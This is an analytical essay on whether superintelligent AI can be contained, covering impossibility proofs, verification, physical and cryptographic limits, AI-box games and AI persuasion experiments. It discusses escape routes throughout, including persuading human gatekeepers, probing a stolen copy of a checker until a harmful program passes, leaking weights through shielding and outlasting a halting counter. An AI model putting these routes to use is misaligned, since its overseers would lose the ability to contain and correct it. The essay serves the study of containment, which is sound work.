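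Some kinds of containment can be described with similar figures. A developer can state how many actions a system may take before a check, or how many bits it may send out. But nobody knows how to quantify how much persuasion a tired employee can withstand. Paul's confidence is therefore reasonable for barriers that can be quantified, and much less so for one that depends on an employee resisting persuasion.

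### A universal checker for harm

The best-known impossibility proof, by Alfonseca and colleagues, concerns a checker that examines a program before anyone runs it.

Let R be a program and D its input, which may describe the whole state of the world. The function Harm(R, D) is TRUE if running R on D would harm people, and FALSE otherwise. A program that computes this function must always finish and give the right answer for every R and D. A second function, Control(R, D), would allow R to run only when Harm(R, D) is FALSE. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no program can compute Harm.

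The impossibility proofs use a result that Alan Turing published in the 1930s, which is that no program can solve the halting problem for every case. The problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. If a program H could always do this correctly, someone could use it to write another program, C. C would read the text of any program and use H to predict whether that program stops when given its own text as input. C would then run forever if H predicts that the program stops, and stop if H predicts that it runs forever. When C is given its own text, it therefore stops exactly when H predicts that it won't, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

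To connect this with harm, Alfonseca and colleagues take any program T and input I, and build a program called HaltHarm(T, I). It does two things:

1. It runs T on I, as a sealed calculation with no effect on the outside world.
2. If that calculation finishes, it does something that harms people.

HaltHarm reaches the second step only if T stops. So Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is TRUE exactly when T stops on I, and a program that computed Harm would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no program computes Harm.

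For example, T might search through the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, unproved for centuries, is that no such number exists. To decide whether this version of HaltHarm is dangerous, the checker would have to settle the conjecture.

HaltHarm takes a few lines to write and has no intelligence, and the harm could be as minor as deleting someone's photographs. The theorem therefore applies to ordinary software, such as spreadsheets, as well as to superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this, noting that people use their phones with confidence even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't eventually lead to nuclear war. To apply the theorem to superintelligence, they also assume that such a system could run any program on any input and would have at least one harmful action available. They conclude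 that the containment problem is "incomputable".

The proof does not assume an all-powerful system. The checker's job is unlimited, because it must judge every possible program without a mistake, however long the program runs. A more limited job may be possible. A checker can find out whether T stops within a trillion steps by running it for that many steps. It could therefore decide whether HaltHarm reaches its harmful step within that time, although predicting the effects of a real system would also require predicting the world around it.

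The impossibility result also depends on how containment is defined. Alfonseca and colleagues call a system containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A checker that blocks every program fails this definition because it also blocks harmless ones. The theorem rules out perfectly separating harmful programs from harmless ones, but it doesn't rule out blocking every program or keeping a computer under twelve metres of concrete. In an earlier preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues called "such containment" impossible. They changed the phrase to "total containment" in the 2021 version, which is closer to what they proved.

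The same mathematics also limits the system. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that no machine, however intelligent, could break the laws of physics or compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't, given enough time and memory. If he is right, a superintelligence couldn't solve the halting problem either, and would have no universal method for predicting whether its guards' programs would catch it. The omniscient system in Arbital's test would know which programs halt, so the omnipotence test and the proof describe different kinds of machine.

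### Checking particular programs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a reply soon after the proof appeared. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but denies that it makes safety impossible, because developers need to check only particular programs, whereas the theorem is about arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Researchers in formal verification, who use mathematical proof to show that software meets a specification, have verified an operating system.

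One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples supports this reply. Among very simple machines of a given size that eventually stop, a busy beaver is one that writes the most symbols. No program can identify the busy beavers of every size, but Alfonseca and colleagues explain that this doesn't rule out finding them for any given size. They reported that the best machine known with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and that about 40 others had not yet been proved to run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that no five-state machine that stops runs for longer.

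Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply about particular programs. They say that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as train schedulers, and that a superintelligence wouldn't be one of them. It would take the state of the world as its input, because people would want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. CSER answers that developers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that even a system better than humans at every task humans routinely face wouldn't have to. People can in principle carry out any program with pencil and paper, but nobody thinks this makes them unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to do for reasons.

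This seems a decisive reply to the theorem, but it is less reassuring about practice. Developers can choose not to let a system run arbitrary programs, yet companies now sell AI agents precisely for their ability to write and run new ones. An operating system's code also has a structure that its programmers intended, while a modern AI model consists of billions of numbers produced by training. CSER itself warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when their behaviour is predictable in principle, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

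Developers can sometimes verify the barrier instead of the AI system, though. If an operating system provably denies a program access to a file, the proof holds whether the program is a calculator or a superintelligence, as long as the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. The same principle applies to the small program that checks mathematical proofs, suggested earlier as a way of using a superintelligence's answers. It can check a proof correctly even if nobody understands how the system found it.

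Fox draws a distinction that helps here, although his own use of it is less convincing. Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can decide, for every program, any question about what it computes, unless the answer is always the same. Fox points out that this covers a program's inputs and outputs but not how it works internally. A contained machine must also avoid leaking secrets while it runs, so he argues that Rice's theorem doesn't show containment to be undecidable. (He grants the result on Alfonseca and colleagues' own definition.)

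But someone could still write a program that runs T without leaking anything, then prints a secret. Deciding whether that program is contained requires deciding whether T stops, so the original difficulty remains even without Rice's theorem. Fox's distinction is more useful for identifying questions that can be answered. Some questions about how a machine is built are easy to answer for every machine, such as how many internal states it has. Whether a computer has a network connection and whether a program has permission to alter a file are similar questions. Much of containment depends on questions like these, which people can answer without predicting everything the program will do.

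### Machines that always stop

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the point about particular programs to system design. It accepts that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI system after the fact, and proposes building systems from components that developers have already proved safe, combined only in ways that preserve the proof. It also argues that every system should provably stop.

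A simple neural network already meets the second condition, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, and then produces its output. If its input is L bits long, a checker could try all 2^L possible inputs and examine every result, so the question is decidable, but checking is rarely practical. Forty characters of plain text take 320 bits, and 2^320 is about 2 × 10^96, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

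Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as it appears. A second program, the judge, examines the input and the proposed output. If the judge rejects the output, the user instead receives a harmless substitute that the judge has approved in advance. The combined system can never produce an output that the judge rejects, however the network works inside. Although they present this as a method of alignment, it is containment in the sense used here, because it limits what gets out without changing the network's dispositions.

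The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge. It is easy to write a judge that checks whether a number lies between 0 and 1, but hard to write one that recognises every harmful piece of advice. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. Their approach moves the problem of defining harm into a separate program without solving it, but it still helps with tasks for which people can specify exactly what counts as an acceptable answer.

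The halting problem arises again with agents. A language model that produces one answer can stop after a fixed number of words, but an agent calls the model repeatedly, acting on each answer before requesting the next. Without a limit on these calls, the whole system may never stop, even though each call does. The judge may also have approved each answer separately without considering their combined effect. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

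They also describe a way to make stopping attractive to the system. Its score would be

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that keeps rising with time until it exceeds any possible reward. This is motivation control, and it works only if the system really does pursue the score. A counter outside the system's reach stops it regardless.

A program that is guaranteed to stop can still do a great deal of damage before it does, and the coffee-fetching system could start a second program before its own counter ran out. Melo and colleagues say that a guarantee of halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make a system aligned, and that even a decidable question may take too long to answer.

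### Yampolskiy's case for uncontrollability

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a broader case that doesn't depend on any single theorem. He begins with the burden of proof, noting that computer scientists usually check that a problem is not in an unsolvable class before they invest in solving it, but that he knows of no proof or even rigorous argument that anyone can control a highly capable AI system. He concludes that people can hope for "safer AI" but never completely safe AI, and that safer AI isn't good enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

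He deliberately analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that controlled it would also control easier systems, and because he expects people to face this case eventually as AI progresses. He accepts that some kinds of control are probably possible in some situations. For example, people can verify every line of a program that plays noughts and crosses, and it is then fully under control.

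Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* summarises several results that support this position, including a paradox that Yampolskiy borrows from logic. If someone gives an AI system the order "Disobey this order", it can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction, so no system can follow every possible order. This is true but doesn't matter much for containment, because prison walls work just as well even though no prisoner could follow that order.

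Another result, Löb's theorem, concerns self-improvement. Haider describes an imaginary system, Deep Thought 1.0, that acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good. To build a more powerful successor, Deep Thought 2.0, it must prove that the successor's actions will be good too. It can't predict them all, so it tries to prove more generally that whatever Deep Thought 2.0 proves to be good really is good. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system of this kind can't in general prove that its own proofs are reliable, and proving that a stronger system's proofs are reliable is no easier.

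This is a serious obstacle to a chain of ever more powerful systems in which each proves that the next is safe, but not to every kind of assurance. The same theorem applies to mathematicians, who still have good reason to trust proofs. Deep Thought 1.0 might also prove something narrower about its successor, such as that the successor can't alter a particular file.

Yampolskiy's choice of the worst case is reasonable for someone who wants a guarantee, and security specialists often make the same choice. If the hardest system could be contained, weaker ones could be too, but failure to contain the hardest doesn't show that weaker ones can't be contained. Yampolskiy leaves the easier and average cases to future work. His argument therefore can't establish that containment is futile for a system that exceeds people in many respects but can't freely improve itself.

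Yampolskiy also says that for existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety". Extinction is all or nothing, but its probability can be reduced, and cutting it from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would be an enormous gain. He could reply that even a small yearly risk becomes large over enough time. As the earlier calculation showed, that depends on whether the yearly risk keeps falling.

Yampolskiy is most convincing on the burden of proof, if one separates whether control is possible from whether to build a superintelligence. The first is a factual question, and the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that it is impossible. Yampolskiy himself quotes Yudkowsky's warning that a claim of impossibility is "an enormously strong statement", because a single counterexample refutes it. The second is a decision, and it seems fair to ask the builders for evidence that the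 system can be controlled, just as an airline can't put a new aircraft into service merely because nobody has proved that it will crash.

### Protection without a guarantee

Haider accepts much the same impossibility results as Yampolskiy but draws a more practical conclusion. Since nobody can predict everything a superintelligence will do and make it comply in every situation, she would put money and computing power into imperfect containment and into detecting unexpected behaviour before it becomes serious. Alfonseca and colleagues also allow for approximate solutions, and say the best anyone can achieve is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful.

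If the error rate really can be arbitrarily small, the theorem gives little reason to think containment is futile. But a rate measured on ordinary programs may be misleading when a system is trying to cause an error. Suppose a checker misses one harmful program in 10,000. If a system submits 100 harmful programs chosen at random, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1 per cent. If the system has a private copy of the checker, it can test harmful programs until one passes, which will take about 10,000 attempts on average, and submit only that one. This takes time and access to the copy, but not unlimited power. Keeping the system from getting a copy of the checker may therefore do more good than making the checker ten times as accurate.

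Developers can also choose which kind of error to accept. A checker can approve only the programs it can prove safe, and refuse the rest. No harmful program gets through if the definition of harm and the assumptions about the hardware are right. The theorem guarantees that such a checker will always refuse some harmless programs too, so developers give up some usefulness. If a company has 1,000 harmless tasks and the checker can prove that 600 are safe, the other 400 must wait for a person or go undone.

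This is a small limitation when the task is to find a mathematical proof, because the checker can recognise a correct one. But nobody can write the definition of harm that the checker would need to judge advice on how to run an economy. A developer who wants that advice has to rely on testing, several imperfect barriers, and perhaps a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for that particular use.

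## Limits set by computation, information and physics

Even researchers who expect enormously capable machines accept that physics would limit them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) says a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The paper still calls such a system "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because physics and the theory of computation would limit it.

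Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that limits exist, but put them far above human abilities. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they say that physics allows minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep and can copy themselves. They add that being far better than humans on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage.

### The RAND proposal

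The most direct attempt to find limits that people can build safeguards on comes from RAND, an American research institute. In the 2025 report *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize that people can build reliable safeguards against a superintelligence, though they don't claim that any defence would be perfect.

They borrow four components from security engineering. Primitives are building blocks based on physics or mathematics, such as a cipher. Protocols set out how the primitives work together, and practices are the real-world rules that keep a protocol usable. A threat model is an exact description of what the attacker can do, which the earlier test for hidden assumptions of omnipotence requires. For the primitives, they draw on earlier RAND work about limits that even a superintelligence couldn't overcome, and select those in computational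 complexity, information theory and the manipulation of the physical world.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate the method with a story. Alice wants to send Bob a secret message, and an AI adversary called AIvan tries to intercept it. They assume greater and greater powers for AIvan, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and the defenders respond by adding layers:

1. They move the keys offline, where AIvan can't find them by searching connected computers.
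2. They add Faraday shielding around the equipment.
3. They adopt post-quantum algorithms, which are ciphers designed to resist quantum computers.
4. They switch to a one-time pad made from true randomness.

Each layer requires AIvan to use more time, computing power or energy, and gives the defenders more chances to notice the attempt. Vermeer and Heitzenrater think practical security consists of delaying and exposing attacks in this way. The layers differ greatly in strength, though, and only the last makes AIvan's computing power irrelevant.

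### Why a one-time pad works against any intelligence

To use a one-time pad, Alice and Bob share a random key as long as the message, and Alice adds the key to the message. They number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, going back to 0 after 25. If the message is STAY and the key is HQZC, the first letter becomes 18 + 7 = 25, or Z, and the whole message becomes ZJZA. Bob subtracts the key and gets STAY.

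AIvan sees only ZJZA. It could try all 26^4 = 456,976 keys, but each would give a different result, so AIvan would simply produce every four-letter string once. The key NVEW gives MOVE, for example, and UYVW gives FLEE. Alice chose her key at random, so these keys are exactly as likely as the real one. For every four-letter message m and ciphertext c,

P(c | m) = 1/26^4.

By Bayes' theorem, P(m | c) = P(m). AIvan may already think Alice is more likely to write STAY than FLEE, but seeing the ciphertext can't change those odds. Claude Shannon published the general proof in 1949. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the ciphertext contains no information about the message except its length.

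The proof requires Alice and Bob to choose the key at random, keep it secret and use it only once. If Alice uses the same key for two messages, AIvan can subtract one ciphertext from the other, which cancels the key and reveals how the messages differ. Soviet agencies reused some pads in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read part of their traffic. Alice must also get the key to Bob safely, and the key must be as long as all the messages she will ever send him combined.

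A one-time pad also doesn't protect a message from alteration. If AIvan guesses that ZJZA means STAY, it can replace it with MBDG, which Bob will read as FLEE. Alice can guard against this with an authentication code, but that is a separate safeguard with its own assumptions.

The same mathematics can protect a key from the people who look after it. If one officer holds a random number and another holds the key minus that number, neither can learn anything about the key without the other's number. Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest splitting secrets this way because AIvan might otherwise get around the technology by persuading one person.

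### The energy needed to try every key

Most encryption uses a short key many times, so an attacker who could try every key would eventually find it. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, or about 1.2 × 10^77. Landauer's principle puts a minimum price on some of the work. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin, which is a warm room, this is

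1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

If testing a key erased only one bit, testing them all would take about 3.3 × 10^56 joules. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, so the search would need the Sun's entire output for about 3 × 10^22 years, or two trillion times the age of the universe.

Rapid progress in computing hardly affects this. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, it would multiply the total by ten billion, but 34 more bits in the key would cancel this. (Some of the growth also comes from better AI methods, which wouldn't speed up a search for keys.)

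The energy figure isn't an absolute limit. Cooling the computer to 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of deep space, would reduce the figure a hundredfold, which makes no practical difference. Reversible computing is a more serious exception. Landauer's principle applies to erasing information, so a computer that erased nothing would in theory have no minimum energy per step, though it would still need time to carry out the steps.

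A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, would need only about 2^128 steps. If each step erased one bit, the whole search would take about 10^18 joules, which is less than the world uses in a day. Energy would then no longer rule out the search, but the time required would still make it impractical. At a trillion steps a second, the search would take about 10^19 years. Sharing the work among a million quantum computers would make it only a thousand times faster.

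These figures apply to an attacker who tries keys one by one. Cryptographers generally can't prove that their ciphers have no shortcut. Careless use can also make a strong cipher weak. If Alice's software derives her 256-bit key from a password of eight lower-case letters, the attacker has only about 209 billion (26^8) passwords to try. At a million guesses a second, that takes less than two and a half days.

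### How much can leak through a shield

Faraday shielding weakens radio signals without removing them entirely, but information theory limits what a weak signal can carry. For a channel with bandwidth B, signal power S and random noise of power N, Shannon showed that the highest reliable rate in bits per second is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N).

Suppose a shield leaves the signal a millionth as strong as the noise, across a bandwidth of a million hertz. No code can then send data reliably at more than about 1.4 bits a second. At that rate, sending out an AI model whose weights fill a terabyte would take more than 170,000 years, but sending a 256-bit key would take about three minutes.

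The same shield could therefore stop a system from copying itself but fail to protect a secret. The calculation also covers only the channel the defenders have measured. If they have overlooked a faster one, the formula remains true but does not give the actual rate at which information leaves.

### Chaos and prediction

Chaos limits what an AI system can predict, even with unlimited computing power, because small uncertainties in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about ten days, since ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, use chaos to explain the "low ceiling" on some tasks, discussed earlier with Hoel's argument.

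Heninger and Johnson report that after about ten days, historical averages predict the weather better than simulations do. Better measurements can extend that limit somewhat, but Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can magnify it until it affects visible events. They also report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though it is an open question whether the whole brain does. If it does, precise long-term manipulation of a person might be impossible for any system.

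This limit is narrower than it sounds. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact behaviour isn't. People also control many things they can't predict. One reader of the essay pointed out that an expert pinball player steers the ball away from the parts of the machine where its path becomes chaotic.

But this kind of control depends on feedback. The pinball player has to watch the ball and keep using the flippers, and another reader observed that someone who loses contact with a chaotic system also loses control of it. A contained AI that can send one message and never learn the result has to predict the message's effects, and chaos may make that impossible. If it talks to the same people every day, it can correct its plan as it goes. Restricting feedback may therefore limit its influence more than restricting the length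 of each message.

### Why hard problems often have easy solutions

Computational complexity is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the goal is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. For 20 cities, there are about 60 quadrillion routes. The problem is NP-hard, which means a fast method for solving every case exactly would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

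Adams (2026) argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that complexity offers "a sturdier foundation" than intuitions about intelligence for judging what AI can do. Complexity is the more precise concept, but the essayist Gwern Branwen shows in *Complexity no Bar to AI* why it constrains a real system much less than one might expect. People have solved a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible.

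These results don't contradict the theory, which, like the halting theorem, is about methods that must work in every case. A delivery company only has to plan for particular addresses, and it can accept a route that is nearly the shortest. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, likewise points out that someone may solve a particular case by exploiting a regularity in it, or avoid the problem altogether. Warehouse owners avoid a problem this way when they put barcodes on the floor so that their robots don't need to see as well as people. Branwen also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, because they would only need better rules of thumb than ours.

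Cryptography can still rely on hard problems because the defender chooses the problem. The defender can pick the key at random, and the attacker must find it exactly, since a nearly right key is usually useless. Even then, the particular cases the cipher uses must be hard, as well as the general problem. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on an NP-hard problem about filling a knapsack. Adi Shamir broke it a few years later because its knapsacks had a hidden structure that made them easy to solve.

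### From an impossible task to a contained system

The fact that some tasks are impossible for a system doesn't show that people can contain it, unless every harmful route includes one of those tasks. AIvan can't work out Alice's message from ZJZA, but it might read the message before she encrypts it or after Bob decrypts it.

Intelligence agencies already work this way. Branwen describes documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents show the agency getting around encryption through equipment, software and legal orders. Branwen concludes that the difficulty of the underlying mathematics is "often among the least of the factors" that determine whether a system is secure.

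A contributor to the discussion of *10 quick takes about AGI* makes a more dramatic version of the same objection. They expect some ciphers to defeat even a superintelligence, but ask why this matters if it can take you and your computer apart atom by atom instead of cracking the key to your bitcoin wallet. This is a good reply to the claim that encryption alone would save humanity, but a weaker one to containment, because a system that can dismantle people has already escaped. A system that is still contained has fewer options, and if a connection can be opened only with a secret key, destroying the computer that holds the key won't open it.

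AIvan also differs from most AI systems that people want to contain, because it is an outsider trying to read other people's messages. A company that uses an AI agent to answer Alice's messages has to let the agent read them. Encryption can keep the messages from everyone else, but the company still has to restrict what the agent does with the information in them.

A provable defence needs a security assumption, such as that the attacker can't tamper with a certain part of the computer or can't solve a certain mathematical problem. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) finds it unclear what the corresponding assumption would be for AI agents. Developers can still limit an agent's permissions and track where information goes, and these measures stop many attacks. But they don't come with a guarantee comparable to the one-time pad's, because nobody has shown that an agent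 must solve an impossible problem to misuse its permissions.

Some of the safeguards in the AIvan story have also failed against ordinary people. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges even though the computers controlling them had no internet connection. People can defeat shielding by carrying information out of the room, and encryption by giving away the key. There is little reason to expect a safeguard that has failed against human attackers to hold against a superintelligence.

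But these failures happened because the real setup differed from the one that a law of physics or mathematics protected, not because any such law was broken. A computer without a network connection still needs software and data, which people bring to it, so it is less isolated than a diagram suggests. Defenders can reduce the difference by removing equipment, forbidding exceptions and checking what goes in and out. These steps don't reveal what the defenders have overlooked, and each one makes the computer less useful.

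People also need time to re-examine the random number generator, the building and the staff when a more capable AI system appears, even though Shannon's proof still holds. Replacing a safeguard can take longer still. The American standards agency NIST invited proposals for post-quantum algorithms in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024. Organisations then had to install them. If AI systems improve substantially every few months, a threat model may be out of date before the defenders have finished responding to it. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* accepts that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives, but still asks what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system.

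The value of delay also depends on who can use it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want safeguards to give people time to observe and respond. But if a system thinks ten thousand times faster than its guards, a day's delay gives it the equivalent of 27 years of thought. That would help the system more than the guards if the remaining obstacle is a puzzle that more thought can solve. If the obstacle is a one-time pad, the extra years don't help, and the guards still have a day to find the system and shut it down.

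## Human gatekeepers and persuasive machines

No matter how good the encryption and shielding are, some people can usually let a contained system out, because someone has to maintain the equipment and decide what to connect it to. A gatekeeper is a person whose consent or action the system would need to get out. No gatekeeper could contain a system that can persuade anyone of anything. A much less persuasive system might also get out, depending on how many people it has to convince and what happens when an attempt fails.

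### The AI-box games

In 2002 Yudkowsky began testing the idea that a gatekeeper could simply keep saying no. One person plays a boxed AI system that is smarter than any human, and the other plays a gatekeeper with sole power to release it. They talk by text for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper holds out, the AI player pays a sum set at $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Yudkowsky played the AI in both games, and both gatekeepers let him out.

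He wrote most of the rules after the second game, and some of them make the AI player's task harder. The gatekeeper must release the AI voluntarily, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper can refuse for bad reasons or no reason, and can drop out of character.

Other rules remove protections that a real laboratory could have. The gatekeeper can't consult friends or hand the decision to a committee. Asking for a week to think doesn't help, because the AI player can announce that the week has passed. If the gatekeeper tests a cancer cure supplied by the AI, the AI player decides the result.

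According to *AI-box experiment*, a wiki article, Yudkowsky later played three more games for stakes of up to $5,000. He won the first and lost the other two, for a total of three wins in five games. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a forum member known as Tuxedage describes winning one game as the gatekeeper and another as the AI, after an earlier loss as the AI. Tuxedage had changed the rules so that the gatekeeper had to read and consider every argument and couldn't look at other websites during the game. Tuxedage lost the next two games. A later post, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, reports another win for an AI player.

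The players almost never publish what they said in a game that the AI won. Under Yudkowsky's rules, neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree. He wanted to stop readers from saying that the winning argument wouldn't have worked on them. This is a fair concern, since a skilled player would presumably have used a different argument on a different person. But the secrecy also prevents anyone else from judging whether the argument would help a real AI system. For example, a gatekeeper might have been persuaded to release a fictional AI because a win would draw attention to the dangers of real ones. One reader of Tuxedage's post had seen the transcript and confirmed that the players followed the rules, but they could have done so and still used such an argument.

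The players also selected themselves. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who recommended boxing and said they couldn't imagine an AI persuading them. Most known players came from a small online community that takes unusual arguments about AI very seriously, and nobody knows how many games went unreported. We therefore can't infer from the results how often a gatekeeper would give in. Yudkowsky calls them "strictly anecdotal evidence".

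The games are still good evidence against the claim that no conversation could change a firm gatekeeper's mind, since a single counterexample is enough to refute it, and here the persuaders were only human. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky uses the games to argue that people often call something impossible when they merely can't see how to do it. But the games don't support the stronger claim that a smart enough system could persuade anybody. Tuxedage thinks gatekeepers should win by default, and calls AI victories the exception. Tuxedage also doubts there is any easy way to control everyone, and suggests looking for whatever would move a particular opponent.

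Another reader later asked SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who lost to Tuxedage, whether the decision to release the AI still seemed right. After some thought, SoundLogic said that it didn't, and described having gone through a "let the AI out of the box phase". A compulsory delay might have outlasted that phase, if the AI couldn't keep talking to the gatekeeper during it.

### Experiments with expert persuaders

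Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence on persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funded the work.

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a human persuader, an AI system, or a chatbot that discussed something unrelated to politics. The persuasive conversations lasted about 14 minutes. Participants then rated their agreement again, and the researchers compared the change with that in the non-political group.

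In most groups of human persuaders, the best performers won prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did compared with AI. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They also chose the policy positions.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Extra shift towards the position, in points |
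|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 selected members of the public | Came through a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
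| AI systems | Instructions to persuade by providing information | About 13 |

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each person in the first two experiments was, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI average. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come mainly from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI systems write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the coached debaters did just as well. Under these limits, the AI systems also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across the groups, more claims went with more persuasion, and inaccurate claims were about as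 persuasive as accurate ones. Participants were also very poor at noticing inaccuracy. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

These results suggest that limiting how much a system can write to its gatekeepers, and how quickly, would be an easy way to help contain it. Chaos is a reason to restrict the feedback it gets as well. But the slower AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. A system limited in this way would also be less useful, since people often want a long answer quickly.

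We can't tell from these figures how often a gatekeeper would give in. The 13-point shift is a change in agreement, not a probability of release, and people can change their opinions about policy without facing any consequences. Participants also weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine, whereas a gatekeeper would know and would have instructions to refuse. On the other hand, a real gatekeeper might talk to the same system every day for months and come to trust it, while most of these conversations ended within 15 minutes.

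Most of the effect had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This is reassuring about a single conversation's effect on somebody's politics, but less so about containment, because a gatekeeper may open a connection before the effect fades. The 2026 follow-up also doesn't show whether making a gatekeeper wait a day or a week before acting would be long enough for the effect to fade.

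### A prediction about self-interest

In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams using simple automated tools, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think AI will be much easier to control if worries about superhuman persuasion are unfounded.

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closest to testing the prediction. After a text conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI system by 21.3 pence. When participants received another £1 and the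 same choice about four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect from either kind of persuader.

The donation experiment doesn't refute the prediction. Giving away money is against someone's interest in a narrow sense, but people often donate voluntarily. Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised this objection to an earlier evaluation, in which an AI model tried to get people to donate a £20 bonus to charity. The objection is even stronger when the sum is £1. The canvassers also worked alone and by text, while the prediction is mainly about teams with tools.

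The result does weaken the reasoning behind Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will be little better than trained humans at persuasion. They think humans are already close to the limit of what anyone can achieve at it, and that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas. In these text conversations, the AI systems did much better than the best human persuaders, and the main reason seems to have been that the humans were slower. Narayanan and Kapoor do say it's unclear how much allowance to make for minor human limitations, such as limited patience. If slowness counts as one, the tie between the debaters and the slower AI supports them, although a system will write at human speed only if someone forces it to.

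The comparison with trained humans matters less for containment than it seems. If a con artist can talk a gatekeeper into opening a connection, so can an AI system that is equally persuasive. A single gatekeeper could therefore be a poor barrier even if the prediction is completely right. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that organisations already have ways of coping with persuasive people, such as requiring a second signature.

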